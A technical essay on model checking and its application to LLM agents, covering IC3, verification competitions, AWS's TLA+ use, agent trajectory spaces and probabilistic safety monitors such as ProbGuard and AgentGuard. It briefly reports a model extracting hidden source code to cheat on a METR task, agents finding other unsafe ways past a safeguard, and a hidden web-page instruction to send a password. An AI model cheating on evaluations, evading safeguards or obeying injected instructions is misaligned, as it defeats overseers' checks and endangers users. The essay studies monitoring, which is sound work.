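In the two-process lock, IC3 may encounter the same unreachable state as before, in which process 1 is critical, process 2 is waiting and the lock is free. The position of process 2 does not matter, because as long as at most one process is critical, no step leads into the group of states in which process 1 is critical and the lock is free. So IC3 can learn the condition "if process 1 is critical, the lock is taken", and the corresponding one for process 2. Together with mutual exclusion, these conditions give the invariant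 from the induction proof.

IC3 may also learn conditions that hold only for a limited number of steps. For example, "Process 1 is not critical" is true within one step of the start but fails after two, so IC3 cannot move it to the second frame.

According to Su and colleagues, IC3 scales better on hardware than interpolation or k-induction. Its main limitation is that each of its conditions can only join single variables or their negations with "or". In a small circuit they describe, the proof depends on four registers satisfying r1 + r2 = r3 + r4. IC3 needs eight conditions to express this equation for the last binary digit alone, and the total grows exponentially with the width of the registers. In the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, 46 problems were not solved by any tool.

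### Language models that suggest invariants and contracts

Su and colleagues use a language model to find invariants that IC3 cannot express compactly. The model reads the circuit's source code and proposes additional conditions, such as the equation above. A bounded check discards proposals that fail within a few steps, and IC3 and k-induction then test the rest. If this test fails, the model receives the counterexample to induction and revises its proposals. Su and colleagues tested the method on three processor designs, with 222 checks against the RISC-V instruction set specification. Conventional model checkers left 76 checks unsolved after five hours each. The new method solved 42 of these within its time limit, but none of the 33 from a processor that handles numbers one bit at a time. It also failed on real multiplication and division, succeeding only when simpler operations replaced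 them.

A wrong suggestion in this system wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the solver must prove every added condition as well as the original property. The model may not change the circuit or add unproved assumptions, and a run where it does either counts as a failure. The guarantee still covers only the properties that people wrote down for the circuit.

BMC-Agent, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Agentic Model Checking*, gives the language model more influence over what a result means. It checks a program one function at a time. The model writes a contract for each function, stating what the function requires from its callers and what it guarantees. The model also chooses the bounds and which kinds of error to look for. A bounded model checker then tests the function against its contract. On 29 Linux driver programs that each contain a reachable error,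 BMC-Agent found 18 errors, while the same checker alone found 10. Sun and colleagues also submitted 42 fixes for Linux itself, and the maintainers had accepted 14 when the results were compiled. On the code of a small operating system, however, only 21 of BMC-Agent's 43 final reports were real bugs.

When BMC-Agent reports a function as clean, the chosen checks found no error within the chosen bounds, for inputs that the contract allows. In one example, a function reads four bytes from memory without checking that they exist. The model first writes a contract that requires only that the address is not null, and the solver finds a call that reads too far. The model then changes the contract to require four readable bytes, and the function passes. The result holds if every caller provides those four bytes. BMC-Agent uses the solver to test added requirements against the calls it finds in the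 program, but other programs may call the function with fewer than four readable bytes.

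## How far was the state explosion tamed?

Each technique in the last four sections makes some enormous systems easy to check and saves little or nothing on others. Complexity theory suggests this will not change, because a method that was fast on every system would also quickly solve a large class of problems that most researchers consider intractable. How well model checking works in practice therefore depends on which systems people build.

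### The theoretical limit

A model checker takes a short description of a system, such as a circuit or the code of some parallel processes. Deciding whether that system can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. This means it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes.

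Reachability belongs to PSPACE, even though explicit search stores exponentially many states. In 1970, Walter Savitch described a search that needs only polynomial space. To check whether state t can be reached from state s in at most 2^i steps, it tries every state u as the midpoint and applies the same procedure to each half, with a limit of 2^(i−1) steps. The lock with twenty processes has 41 variables, so the procedure nests at most 41 levels deep. Each level stores three states of 41 bits, so the whole search fits into less than a kilobyte, but it may need about 10^518 calls.

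Reachability is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, because any program that runs in m bits of memory is itself a transition system with roughly m variables. Each state is the content of the memory, and each step is one instruction. Whether the program ever outputs "yes" is then a reachability question. We can also build the same system from parallel processes, with one small process for each memory cell. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including all NP-complete ones. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, but few researchers expect one.

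The algorithm of Clarke, Emerson and Sistla is consistent with this, because its running time is proportional to the number of states, which can be exponential in the length of the system's description.

PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder than the satisfiability problems that SAT solvers handle. The values that make a formula true are a short proof that it is satisfiable, but a counterexample in model checking can be exponentially long, for example if a 64-bit counter fails only at its highest value.

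All of this concerns the worst case. A system translated from an arbitrary program may have none of the regularities that the techniques exploit. It executes one instruction at a time, so there are no alternative orders to skip. Its bits may depend on each other in ways that no small diagram or abstraction can represent, and its only path may be too long for a bounded search. Engineers rarely build such systems deliberately, and all four techniques easily handle the lock with twenty processes.

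### Reductions on realistic models

In *Fighting State Space Explosion*, Pelánek examined how much reductions save in explicit search on models that people want to check, using research up to about 2008. He graded the quality of the experiments in more than 100 papers from 1 to 4 and compared the grades with the savings the papers reported. He then added results from his own large experiments.

Most papers reported that their technique reduced memory use to between 10 and 50 percent of what a full search needs. Papers with more dramatic results tended to have weaker experiments, often on just a few toy models. The reported savings did not improve over the years. Only about 40 percent of the papers compared their technique with similar ones. Pelánek acknowledges that his grades are slightly subjective.

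In his own experiments, he used models distributed with existing tools, a public benchmark collection and some published case studies:

| Technique | Memory still needed | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring variables that the program will overwrite before reading | 10–90% | Nearly all models |
| Partial-order reduction | 5–90% | Some models |
| Merging consecutive steps into one | 50–95% | Similar models to partial-order reduction |
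| Symmetry reduction | 8–50% | A few symmetric models |
| Deleting some visited states from memory | Mostly 10–30% | With a suitable deletion strategy |
| Compressing each stored state | About 60% | Most models |

No single technique reduced memory use on real models to much less than 5 percent of the original. Distributing the search over 20 workstations typically made it four to six times as fast.

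A reduction to 5 percent lets the same computer check a system with 20 times as many states. For the lock, that allows only four more processes, because each process slightly more than doubles the number of states. Yet partial-order reduction cut the lock with twenty processes from 11,534,336 states to 60, and the saving would be greater with more processes. Pelánek criticizes research papers for this kind of example, in which a simple model has an artificially high parameter. Such examples show how a technique works, but they are weak evidence of its usual benefit.

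Pelánek also found that partial-order reduction saves about as much as ignoring dead variables, the first technique in the table, although researchers had published far more papers on partial-order reduction. He suspects it attracted them because it offers more theory to study.

### What current tools can solve

Three regular competitions test today's tools, including the symbolic and SAT-based tools that Pelánek left out. The table lists the tool that solved the most problems in each group.

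| Competition | Problems | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2025, safety | 330 | rIC3: 274 (83%) |
| Hardware 2025, liveness | 264 | nuXmv: 220 (83%) |
| Hardware 2025, designs with arrays | 310 | Pono: 165 (53%) |
| Model Checking Contest 2026 | about 236,000 values | Tapaal: 200,985 (85%) |
| Software (SV-COMP) 2026, C programs | 36,402 | CPAchecker: 21,632 (59%) |

We cannot compare these percentages directly. The hardware organizers, for example, first removed 5,412 problems that every participating tool had solved within ten seconds.

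*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results for 11 teams. Each tool had one hour per problem, with 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory. The leading tool for safety problems, rIC3, builds on the IC3 algorithm. Together, the tools left 86 of the 594 problems in the first two rows unsolved, including 46 safety problems. Another 640 problems, described with whole numbers instead of single bits, included the 310 designs with arrays. Of these 640, 171 remained unsolved, and well over half of those involved arrays.

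For the safety problems in the first row, a tool that claimed a property holds also had to supply a certificate, essentially an inductive invariant, for a separate program to check. Solving the 594 problems took 900 hours, and checking the answers took 33. The checker rejected 9 of 992 certificates for correct systems, so even leading tools sometimes fail to justify their answers. According to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025), the requirement did not make tools less efficient. In 2024 rIC3 had to produce certificates and still outperformed the previous leader, ABC, which produced none.

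The Model Checking Contest tests tools on parallel systems modelled as Petri nets, in which steps move tokens between places and a state is the number of tokens in each place. The 2026 edition had 147 models in 1,953 sizes, including a new model of a supply chain with up to 130,004 places. Tools had to count states, find upper bounds and check formulas. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that all tools together computed 79.01 percent of the values. This figure apparently omits values that only one tool found, since Tapaal alone computed about 85 percent. The most successful tool for counting states was tedd, which uses decision diagrams, so storing whole sets compactly is still a good approach when the question is about the whole set.

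**Software.** In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) evaluated 61 tools for C. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per problem. CPAchecker solved the most problems, but UAutomizer, which refines abstractions, won with a score of 16,550. The score weights categories equally, regardless of size, and UAutomizer did better on concurrency, termination and integer overflow.

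The category with code from real systems, such as Linux drivers and Intel firmware, was harder. Its winner, Mopsa, solved 1,920 of 4,394 problems, or 44 percent. Wrong answers were rare among the overall leaders. UAutomizer declared three faulty programs correct and reported errors in seven correct ones, while CPAchecker made four mistakes, all false alarms. A sound method can still give a wrong proof if its implementation has a bug or uses a different interpretation of C from the benchmark's.

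### An error 35 steps deep at Amazon

Competition problems come with a finished model and property, but engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to write both. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes their use of formal specification and model checking since 2011. They describe a system's possible steps and its requirements in TLA+, a language that uses simple mathematics, and a model checker called TLC searches the resulting states.

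The first big success was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customer data in several data centres. One of its designers had already written informal correctness proofs and tested the code extensively with simulated network faults. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and specifying the mechanisms for copying data and recovering from failures. TLC ran on ten machines with eight cores each and found an error that could lose data. The error required a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with other processing. The shortest path to it had 35 high-level steps.

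Design reviews, code reviews and tests had missed this error. If each of the 35 steps were one of three equally likely events, a random test would follow that exact path about once in 5 × 10^16 attempts. Other paths could lead to the same error, so the real chance of hitting it was higher, but the example shows why long tests on real hardware can miss such a fault. The model checker later found two errors in other algorithms, both serious.

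By 2015, seven AWS teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Engineers typically got useful results after two to three weeks, with some learning TLA+ in their free time. The services discussed in the article have since become some of the most widely used at AWS, according to Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*.

The engineers avoided much of the state explosion by checking a design of a few hundred lines instead of the code, which they say has an astronomical number of reachable states. The check therefore cannot find mistakes made while turning the design into code. It also covers only the system size they gave TLC, which they chose to be large enough to give them high confidence.

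Some failures were outside the model. For example, a server may slow down briefly, causing its clients' requests to time out. The clients then retry, which slows the server further. No step violates the design's logic, but customers cannot use the service. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict such behavior.

### Why tools combine several methods

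Nobody can reliably tell in advance which method will work on a new system. A tool that runs ten methods in turn for short periods takes at most about ten times as long as the best of them, while a tool that relies on one unsuitable method may never finish. Running the methods side by side on several processor cores takes even less time. In the hardware competition, rIC3 used almost 16 times as much processor time as elapsed time, so it kept nearly all 16 cores busy.

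Different methods did best on different problems. On the hardware safety problems, aIC3 was the fastest tool on 130 and rIC3 on only 44, but rIC3 solved 24 more problems overall. The six main categories for C programs in SV-COMP had six different winners. Pelánek compared nine ways of searching for errors in 54 models too large for a full search, and the most successful was best on just over a quarter of them. A random walk, which chooses each step at random, performed poorly on average but found errors in models where other methods failed.

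Combining methods can also make them more effective, as with bounded search and induction in k-induction. The savings from different kinds of reduction can multiply. If four independent techniques, each on its own, cut memory use to 50, 50, 60 and 20 percent of the original, together they would cut it to 3 percent. The savings do not multiply when techniques remove the same redundancy, so Pelánek recommends combining simple techniques of different types.

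CPAchecker uses most of the 24 techniques and features that Beyer and Strejček list. The results of the Model Checking Contest (2025) record techniques including decision diagrams, partial-order reduction, satisfiability solving and random walks. However, combining tools does not guarantee a better result. Nacpa, which selects among existing verification tools, scored 21,627 points on the C programs, while CPAchecker scored 27,979.

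### What the successes had in common

All these successes relied on the same three conditions:

1. **A transition relation written down in advance.** From any state, the checker could work out every possible next step. A circuit already provides this information. SLAM extracted it from C code, with hand-written replacements for Windows functions, and Amazon's engineers wrote it themselves, including steps for crashes, network faults and actions by human operators. Dynamic partial-order reduction runs the real program, but it has to control which process moves next and get the same result whenever it repeats the same steps.

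2. **A precise property.** The checker needed a requirement that each path either satisfies or violates. Amazon's engineers required, for example, that the system never lose or corrupt committed data. The C programs in SV-COMP are checked against only six properties, such as freedom from integer overflow.

3. **Structure that the method could exploit.** BDDs need variables that share little information under a good order, and partial-order reduction needs steps that do not conflict. Abstraction needs details that do not affect the property. Bounded checking needs errors at a reachable depth, and the methods that extend it to full proofs need an invariant they can find and express.

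People can meet the first two conditions by writing a model and a requirement, though this may be difficult. The third depends on the system, and its designers can influence it, as Microsoft's tried to do with the newer driver interface.

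## How does an agent's trajectory space differ from a state space?

We can describe the runs of a language model agent as a transition system too. But in the most direct description, the state includes everything that has happened in the run so far, so two different paths never lead to the same state. Explicit search then loses its main advantage over trying every path separately.

### One step of an agent run

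An agent run involves a model, a harness and an environment. The environment is everything the agent's tools can read or change, such as files, databases and web pages. The context is the text the model receives as input: the task, the model's earlier messages and tool calls, and their results. Each step has three stages:

1. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats this until the action, such as a command, is complete.
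2. The harness carries out the action with the appropriate tool, which may change the environment.
3. The harness adds the tool's result to the context.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, describe this as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For a task x and a state s, the language model gives each action a the probability π(a | x, s). The environment determines P(s′ | x, s, a), the probability that this action leads to state s′. From a given initial state s₁, a run of H steps has the probability:

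π(a₁ | x, s₁) · P(s₂ | x, s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | x, s₂) · … · π(a_H | x, s_H)

In Kwok and colleagues' version, the state is the history of the interaction. The history determines the model's probabilities, but not always what a tool returns. If an agent opens a file for the first time, the result depends on the file's content, which may not be in the history. They can leave the content out of the state because P can represent uncertainty about it. A checker that has to return to a state and continue from there needs the file itself, so a complete state consists of the context and the environment.

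### Counting sequences and texts

If an agent can choose among 10 distinguishable actions at each step, a run of 50 steps has 10^50 possible sequences of actions. If we count texts instead of actions, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 500 tokens per step, there are 10^2500 possible texts for a single step and 10^125,000 for the whole run. Neither count includes the different results the tools might return.

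These numbers alone are a poor guide to how hard the agent is to check, because they count paths, and a system can have many paths but few states, as the two-process lock does. Even a huge number of states can be easy to handle if a small diagram represents them all.

The counts also include every sequence equally, although some are far more likely than others. Suppose that at every step one action has a probability of 91 percent and each of the other nine has 1 percent. About 97 percent of runs then contain at most eight of the unlikely actions. There are about 2.4 × 10^16 such sequences, a tiny fraction of the 10^50. Checking only these sequences would miss faults that occur only in rarer runs but cover most of what the agent does in practice.

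Many different token sequences can express the same thing. Rewording a comment in a program, for example, changes the text but not what the program does. If a step has 500 tokens and each has a probability of 90 percent, that exact text has a probability of about 10^−23, even if the model will almost certainly take the action the text expresses.

### How long today's runs are

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the 50 percent time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Length here is the time a human expert needs, not the number of steps the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

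*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, from November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

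The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Agents also do worse on everyday work than on benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates a 35 percent success rate in October 2026 on the company's own research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

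We cannot convert these figures directly into a number of steps, but longer tasks generally need longer runs. In the example above, going from 50 steps to 100 increases the number of sequences from 10^50 to 10^100.

### Why histories never meet

Suppose an agent operates the lock's processes through a tool whose only command moves an idle process to waiting. If the agent moves processes 1 and 2 to waiting, the environment ends up in the same state whichever it moves first. However, the context lists the commands in the order the agent gave them, so runs with different orders end in different states.

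| | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of the environment, 2^n | 4 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Possible histories | 5 | 9,864,101 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

The same is true of any system that keeps its full history. Each step only adds to the history, so deleting the last step gives the only history that could have come before. Exactly one path therefore leads to each state, and the states form a tree whose branches never rejoin. A search of a tree never finds a state that is already in its visited set, so the set takes up memory without saving any work. The 10^50 sequences of actions from the earlier example lead to 10^50 different states.

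Undoing an action does not return an agent to an earlier state. If the agent creates a file and then deletes it, the environment may be as it was before, but the context contains both commands. The agent's tree therefore has no loops. The search of the two-process lock ended after 8 states, although the lock can run forever, because its runs loop back to states already searched. A search of an agent's tree ends only when every run has ended, for example because the harness allows at most 50 steps.

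A checker that ignored the context and compared only the environments could miss violations. Suppose an agent reads a harmless web page in one run and, in another, a page with a hidden instruction to send a password to a stranger. The files are the same in both runs, but the agent may act very differently from then on. If the checker explored the harmless run first, it would treat the other as already visited and skip the rest of it, where the agent might send the password.

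Merging states was valid for the lock because each state determined everything that could happen next. Before merging agent histories, someone has to define when two histories count as equal, for example by learning groups of similar histories from recorded runs.

### A finite Markov chain, in theory

A language model can read at most K tokens at once, a limit called its context window, so the number of possible contexts is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) uses this to show that any such model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain. The chain's states are all sequences of up to K tokens from a vocabulary of T tokens. Each new token goes at the end of the sequence, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

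With T = 2 and K = 3, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model of this size on zeros and ones, then prompted it with all 14 sequences to obtain the complete table of transition probabilities. Different histories can reach the same state in this chain. After both 0000 and 1000, the window contains only 000, and adding another 0 leads back to 000. Explicit search could check this system immediately.

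The tree argument therefore applies only until the window is full. After that, two histories can reach the same state, but only if their last K tokens are identical. This hardly ever happens with a real model, since even a single 500-token step is unlikely to recur word for word.

The chain is also far too large to write down. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10^9632. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 200,000 tokens would give about 10^1,000,000 states. BDDs are unlikely to help because any token in the context can affect the next one, and it is unclear what other compact notation could replace them.

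Zekri and colleagues also prove that the chain eventually settles into a long-run distribution that does not depend on the prompt. After n tokens, its remaining distance from that distribution is at most:

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

Here, ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K tokens. Until the model has produced two full windows of text, the exponent is 0 and the bound is 1, a limit that holds for any two distributions. There are T^K possible full windows and their probabilities add up to 1, so ε is at most 1/T^K and the bound falls extremely slowly. For GPT-3, it stays close to 1 for more than 10^9600 windows of text. In any case, people who check an agent want to know what it does after a particular prompt.

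This chain describes a model that only continues its own text. When an agent calls a tool, some of the next tokens come from outside the model, so the state must also include the environment. If the tools can reach the public internet, nobody can list that environment's states.

### Testing the conditions for model checking

Model checking succeeded on systems whose transition relation was written down in advance. For an agent, this relation consists of the model's probabilities and the environment's responses. The company that runs a model can compute its probabilities for any context, but outsiders often cannot. Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which let them see up to 20 of the most likely tokens at a position. They needed a workaround for models that reveal no probabilities.

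A checker could in principle use a command-line tool's code to describe that part of the agent's environment, but no such description exists for a person who answers an email. Engineers can replace parts of the environment with simulations, as Microsoft did with Windows functions for SLAM, but they run the same risk of leaving out something the real environment does.

Even with a complete transition relation, the usual question of whether a system can reach a given state would be less useful for an agent. Softmax, the final operation in a language model, gives every token a probability above zero, so every text is possible at every step unless the sampling software excludes unlikely tokens. A checker would therefore always report that the agent could delete a certain file if the tools and the harness permit it. It is more useful to ask how likely the deletion is and whether the harness prevents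 it.

Model checkers also have to compute successor states quickly. EMC processed about 100 states per second in the 1980s. For one agent step, a checker may have to generate hundreds of tokens and then wait for a tool to finish. METR's evaluations consist of about 1,000 runs, which would take around a day if nothing went wrong. In practice, they take at least one to two weeks, including repairs and review. At 1,000 runs a day, checking the 2.4 × 10^16 likely sequences in the earlier example would take about 65 billion years. The checker must also return to an earlier state to try a different action. It can restore files from a copy, but it cannot undo the sending of an email.

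The next condition is a property that a program can decide. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines safety properties for agents as temporal logic formulas about a finite sequence of actions and states. One example is that authentication must come before data access. A checker can test this without storing the whole history, because one extra bit can record whether the agent has authenticated.

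Many requirements are harder to express in this way. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. It can also be hard to judge whether an agent did its task correctly. Kwok and colleagues had a language model score pairs of runs, one successful and one failed, on tasks in a command-line environment. The successful run received the higher score in 73 to 78 percent of pairs, depending on the scoring method.

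An agent's final state may not be enough to tell whether it broke a rule. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A copied answer can leave the same files as a genuine solution, so a rule against cheating has to refer to the history. A checker that keeps the whole history has the evidence but can't merge any states. Merging states requires dropping some of the history, and someone must know in advance which part will matter.

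Model checking also relied on exploitable structure. Unlike a circuit, a language model gets its behavior from training, and nobody designed it to be easy to divide up. Its behavior may still be regular in ways that help. On METR tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. On those two thirds, the outcome apparently did not depend on which of the many possible texts the model produced. This evidence is limited because METR usually runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90 percent chance of success would succeed all six times about half the time.

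### Probabilities and ordinary code

For most parallel programs, nobody knows how likely the scheduler is to choose each order of steps, so a model checker has to treat every order as possible. A language model, by contrast, assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text. Someone with access to these probabilities can look for likely violations first or estimate how often a violation occurs. The probability of an action is harder to compute because it is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that express it.

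The harness, unlike the model, is ordinary software that engineers can read, check and change. If n agents can reach a shared file only through the harness, and the harness enforces the rules of the correct lock, then the lock's inductive invariant applies unchanged. The invariant does not refer to the agents' texts, so mutual exclusion holds for any number of agents, whatever they write.

This proof does not guarantee that the agents finish their work, since one agent might, for example, never release the lock. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions through tools. A safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

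## Can agent histories be grouped into a small model?

Almost no two agent histories are identical, so we group those that agree on the facts relevant to a prediction. To predict whether a household robot will leave a stove unattended, we might record only whether the stove is on, where the robot is and how long it has been away from the stove. Histories that match on all three count as one abstract state. We then use recorded runs to estimate how often the robot moves from one abstract state to another. These frequencies serve as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

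SLAM grouped the states of device drivers in much the same way, but it derived the steps between groups from the driver's code. In a model of an agent, these steps have to be learned from examples.

### From recorded runs to a probability

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, present a monitor that warns of a safety violation before it happens. In their main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in five steps:

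1. Experts choose yes-or-no predicates. Here they ask whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for the maximum time.
2. The program turns each moment of a recorded run into a list of answers. Three questions allow eight lists, and the experts exclude any that make no sense.
3. It counts how often each list follows each other list. With the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, 31 of 184 transitions lead to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85 percent.
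4. It adds 1 to the count of every transition the experts consider possible, so that a possible transition has some probability even if no run contains it. This is called smoothing. Transitions the experts have ruled out, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, stay at zero.
5. During a new run, a model checker computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes.

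Smoothing changes the estimated probabilities most in states that the runs rarely visit. Suppose a state has four possible transitions and one never occurred. If the runs left that state 20 times, the missing transition gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4 percent. If they left it only twice, the missing transition gets 1/6, or about 17 percent.

The query in step 5 is P=? [G ¬unsafe], which asks how likely it is that the system never enters an unsafe state. The model checker answers it by solving equations. Suppose an agent in the kitchen with the stove on either finishes cooking or leaves the room, each with probability 0.5. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the rule. If k is the risk of an eventual violation from the kitchen and a is the risk while away, then:

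k = 0.5 · a and a = 0.1 + 0.9 · k

The solution is k ≈ 0.09 and a ≈ 0.18. With θ = 0.9, the monitor does not intervene while the agent cooks, because the agent is 91 percent likely to stay safe. When the agent leaves the kitchen, this probability falls to 82 percent and the monitor intervenes.

ProbGuard can halt the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning names the rule, the current state and the risky transition, and the agent decides how to respond.

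Some rules depend on the past. For example, one traffic rule gives a car ten seconds to stop after it meets a yellow light at a stop line. ProbGuard handles this rule by adding a countdown to the state. At ten steps per second, the countdown has 101 values. Two more values, "no deadline running" and "deadline missed", bring the total to 103. This can make the model up to 103 times as large, but the state does not need to include the rest of the history.

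### Household tasks and simulated driving

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. ProbGuard learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halting | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
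| Halting | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halting | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37 percent and preserved 80.4 percent of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behavior by 93.60 percent, but the agent completed about one task in ten.

A monitor that halted runs at random before they started would reduce unsafe behavior and completion by the same proportion. ProbGuard did better at every threshold. At θ = 0.5, for example, halting cut unsafe behavior by 47 percent and completion by 31 percent. The chain therefore contains information about risk, but ProbGuard also stops many runs that would have ended well.

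The researchers also compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules after each action. ProbGuard used 12.05 percent fewer tokens. Their table of unsafe behavior does not include AgentSpec, so it does not show which prevents more violations.

The other test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. Apollo contains no language model, so the test shows that the method works on another kind of system but is not evidence about language model agents. ProbGuard again learned from 30 runs per scenario. Wang and colleagues measured how many seconds before a violation ProbGuard gave its first warning, and compared ProbGuard with REDriver, which measures how close values such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule.

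| Rule in each scenario | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver, lowest threshold | REDriver, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 0 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 0 s | 3.30 s |
| No collision | 0.34 s | 23.87 s | 0.38 s | 0.77 s |
| Red light | 0.01 s | 15.15 s | 0 s | 3.53 s |
| Red light | 6.22 s | 21.06 s | 4.08 s | 8.04 s |
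| No collision | 12.57 s | 38.66 s | 0.58 s | 1.71 s |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.21 s | 0.77 s |

At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe runs from six other scenarios, and its earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation. But three of the seven warnings came less than a second before it, and one came only 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its computation. Raising θ gave earlier warnings, but the false alarm rate rose to 75 percent at 0.5 and to 100 percent at 0.7, the setting that produced the 38.66-second warning.

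At its highest threshold, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios and later in two. Wang and colleagues give no false alarm rates for REDriver, so we cannot compare the two at the same false alarm rate.

### What the sample-size analysis assumes

Wang and colleagues also calculated how many runs ProbGuard would need for a formal guarantee that its estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value, with 95 percent confidence. It would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task, and between 185 and 1,016 per driving scenario. With 30 runs, neither test has this guarantee. The researchers say they wanted to see whether the monitor is useful with little data.

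The household numbers vary so much because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up to a large error in the final answer. The bound grows with the square of a factor that measures this amplification. The factor ranged from 1 to 481 for household tasks, but for driving it was between 10 million and 100 million because the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9 percent of steps. The researchers therefore calculated the driving figures without smoothing, which gives a weaker guarantee and assumes that transitions missing from the runs have probability zero.

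Both calculations assume that the abstract states form a Markov chain. If the experts left out a fact that affects future risk, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover a poor choice of predicates.

The guarantee also applies only to the agent that produced the recorded runs. ProbGuard does not update its chain during use, so once it adds a warning to the prompt, it is using runs without warnings to predict the behavior of an agent that has read one.

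### Learning while the agent works

Koohestani (2025) describes AgentGuard, a monitor that starts without any recorded runs. In a configuration file, a developer lists the possible states, the actions and the properties to check. Every tool call then sends a report to AgentGuard, which updates its transition counts. At intervals, AgentGuard passes the updated model to the probabilistic model checker Storm, and it can raise an alert if a result crosses a threshold.

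AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of tool from the outcome. For example, after the agent runs a test suite, the tests may pass, fail or time out, each with its own probability. Storm can then compute the highest probability of success over all possible ways of choosing tools. This probability can be high even if the agent usually chooses badly.

Koohestani illustrates the method with RepairAgent, which fixes bugs using 14 tools. In the example, after forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75 percent of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25 percent. AgentGuard can use a model built from such probabilities to estimate how likely the agent is to fix the bug, how many more cycles it will need, and how likely it is never to write a fix. A very high expected number of cycles suggests that the agent is stuck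 in a loop.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani does not report how many runs it learned from or how accurate its predictions were. Its early estimates are bound to be rough, because after one observation the observed outcome has a frequency of 100 percent. A developer still has to define the states.

### Learning the predicates

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to AgentGuard, chooses the predicates automatically. It records variables at every tool call, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. It then looks for the yes-or-no question whose answer best predicts which tool the agent will call next.

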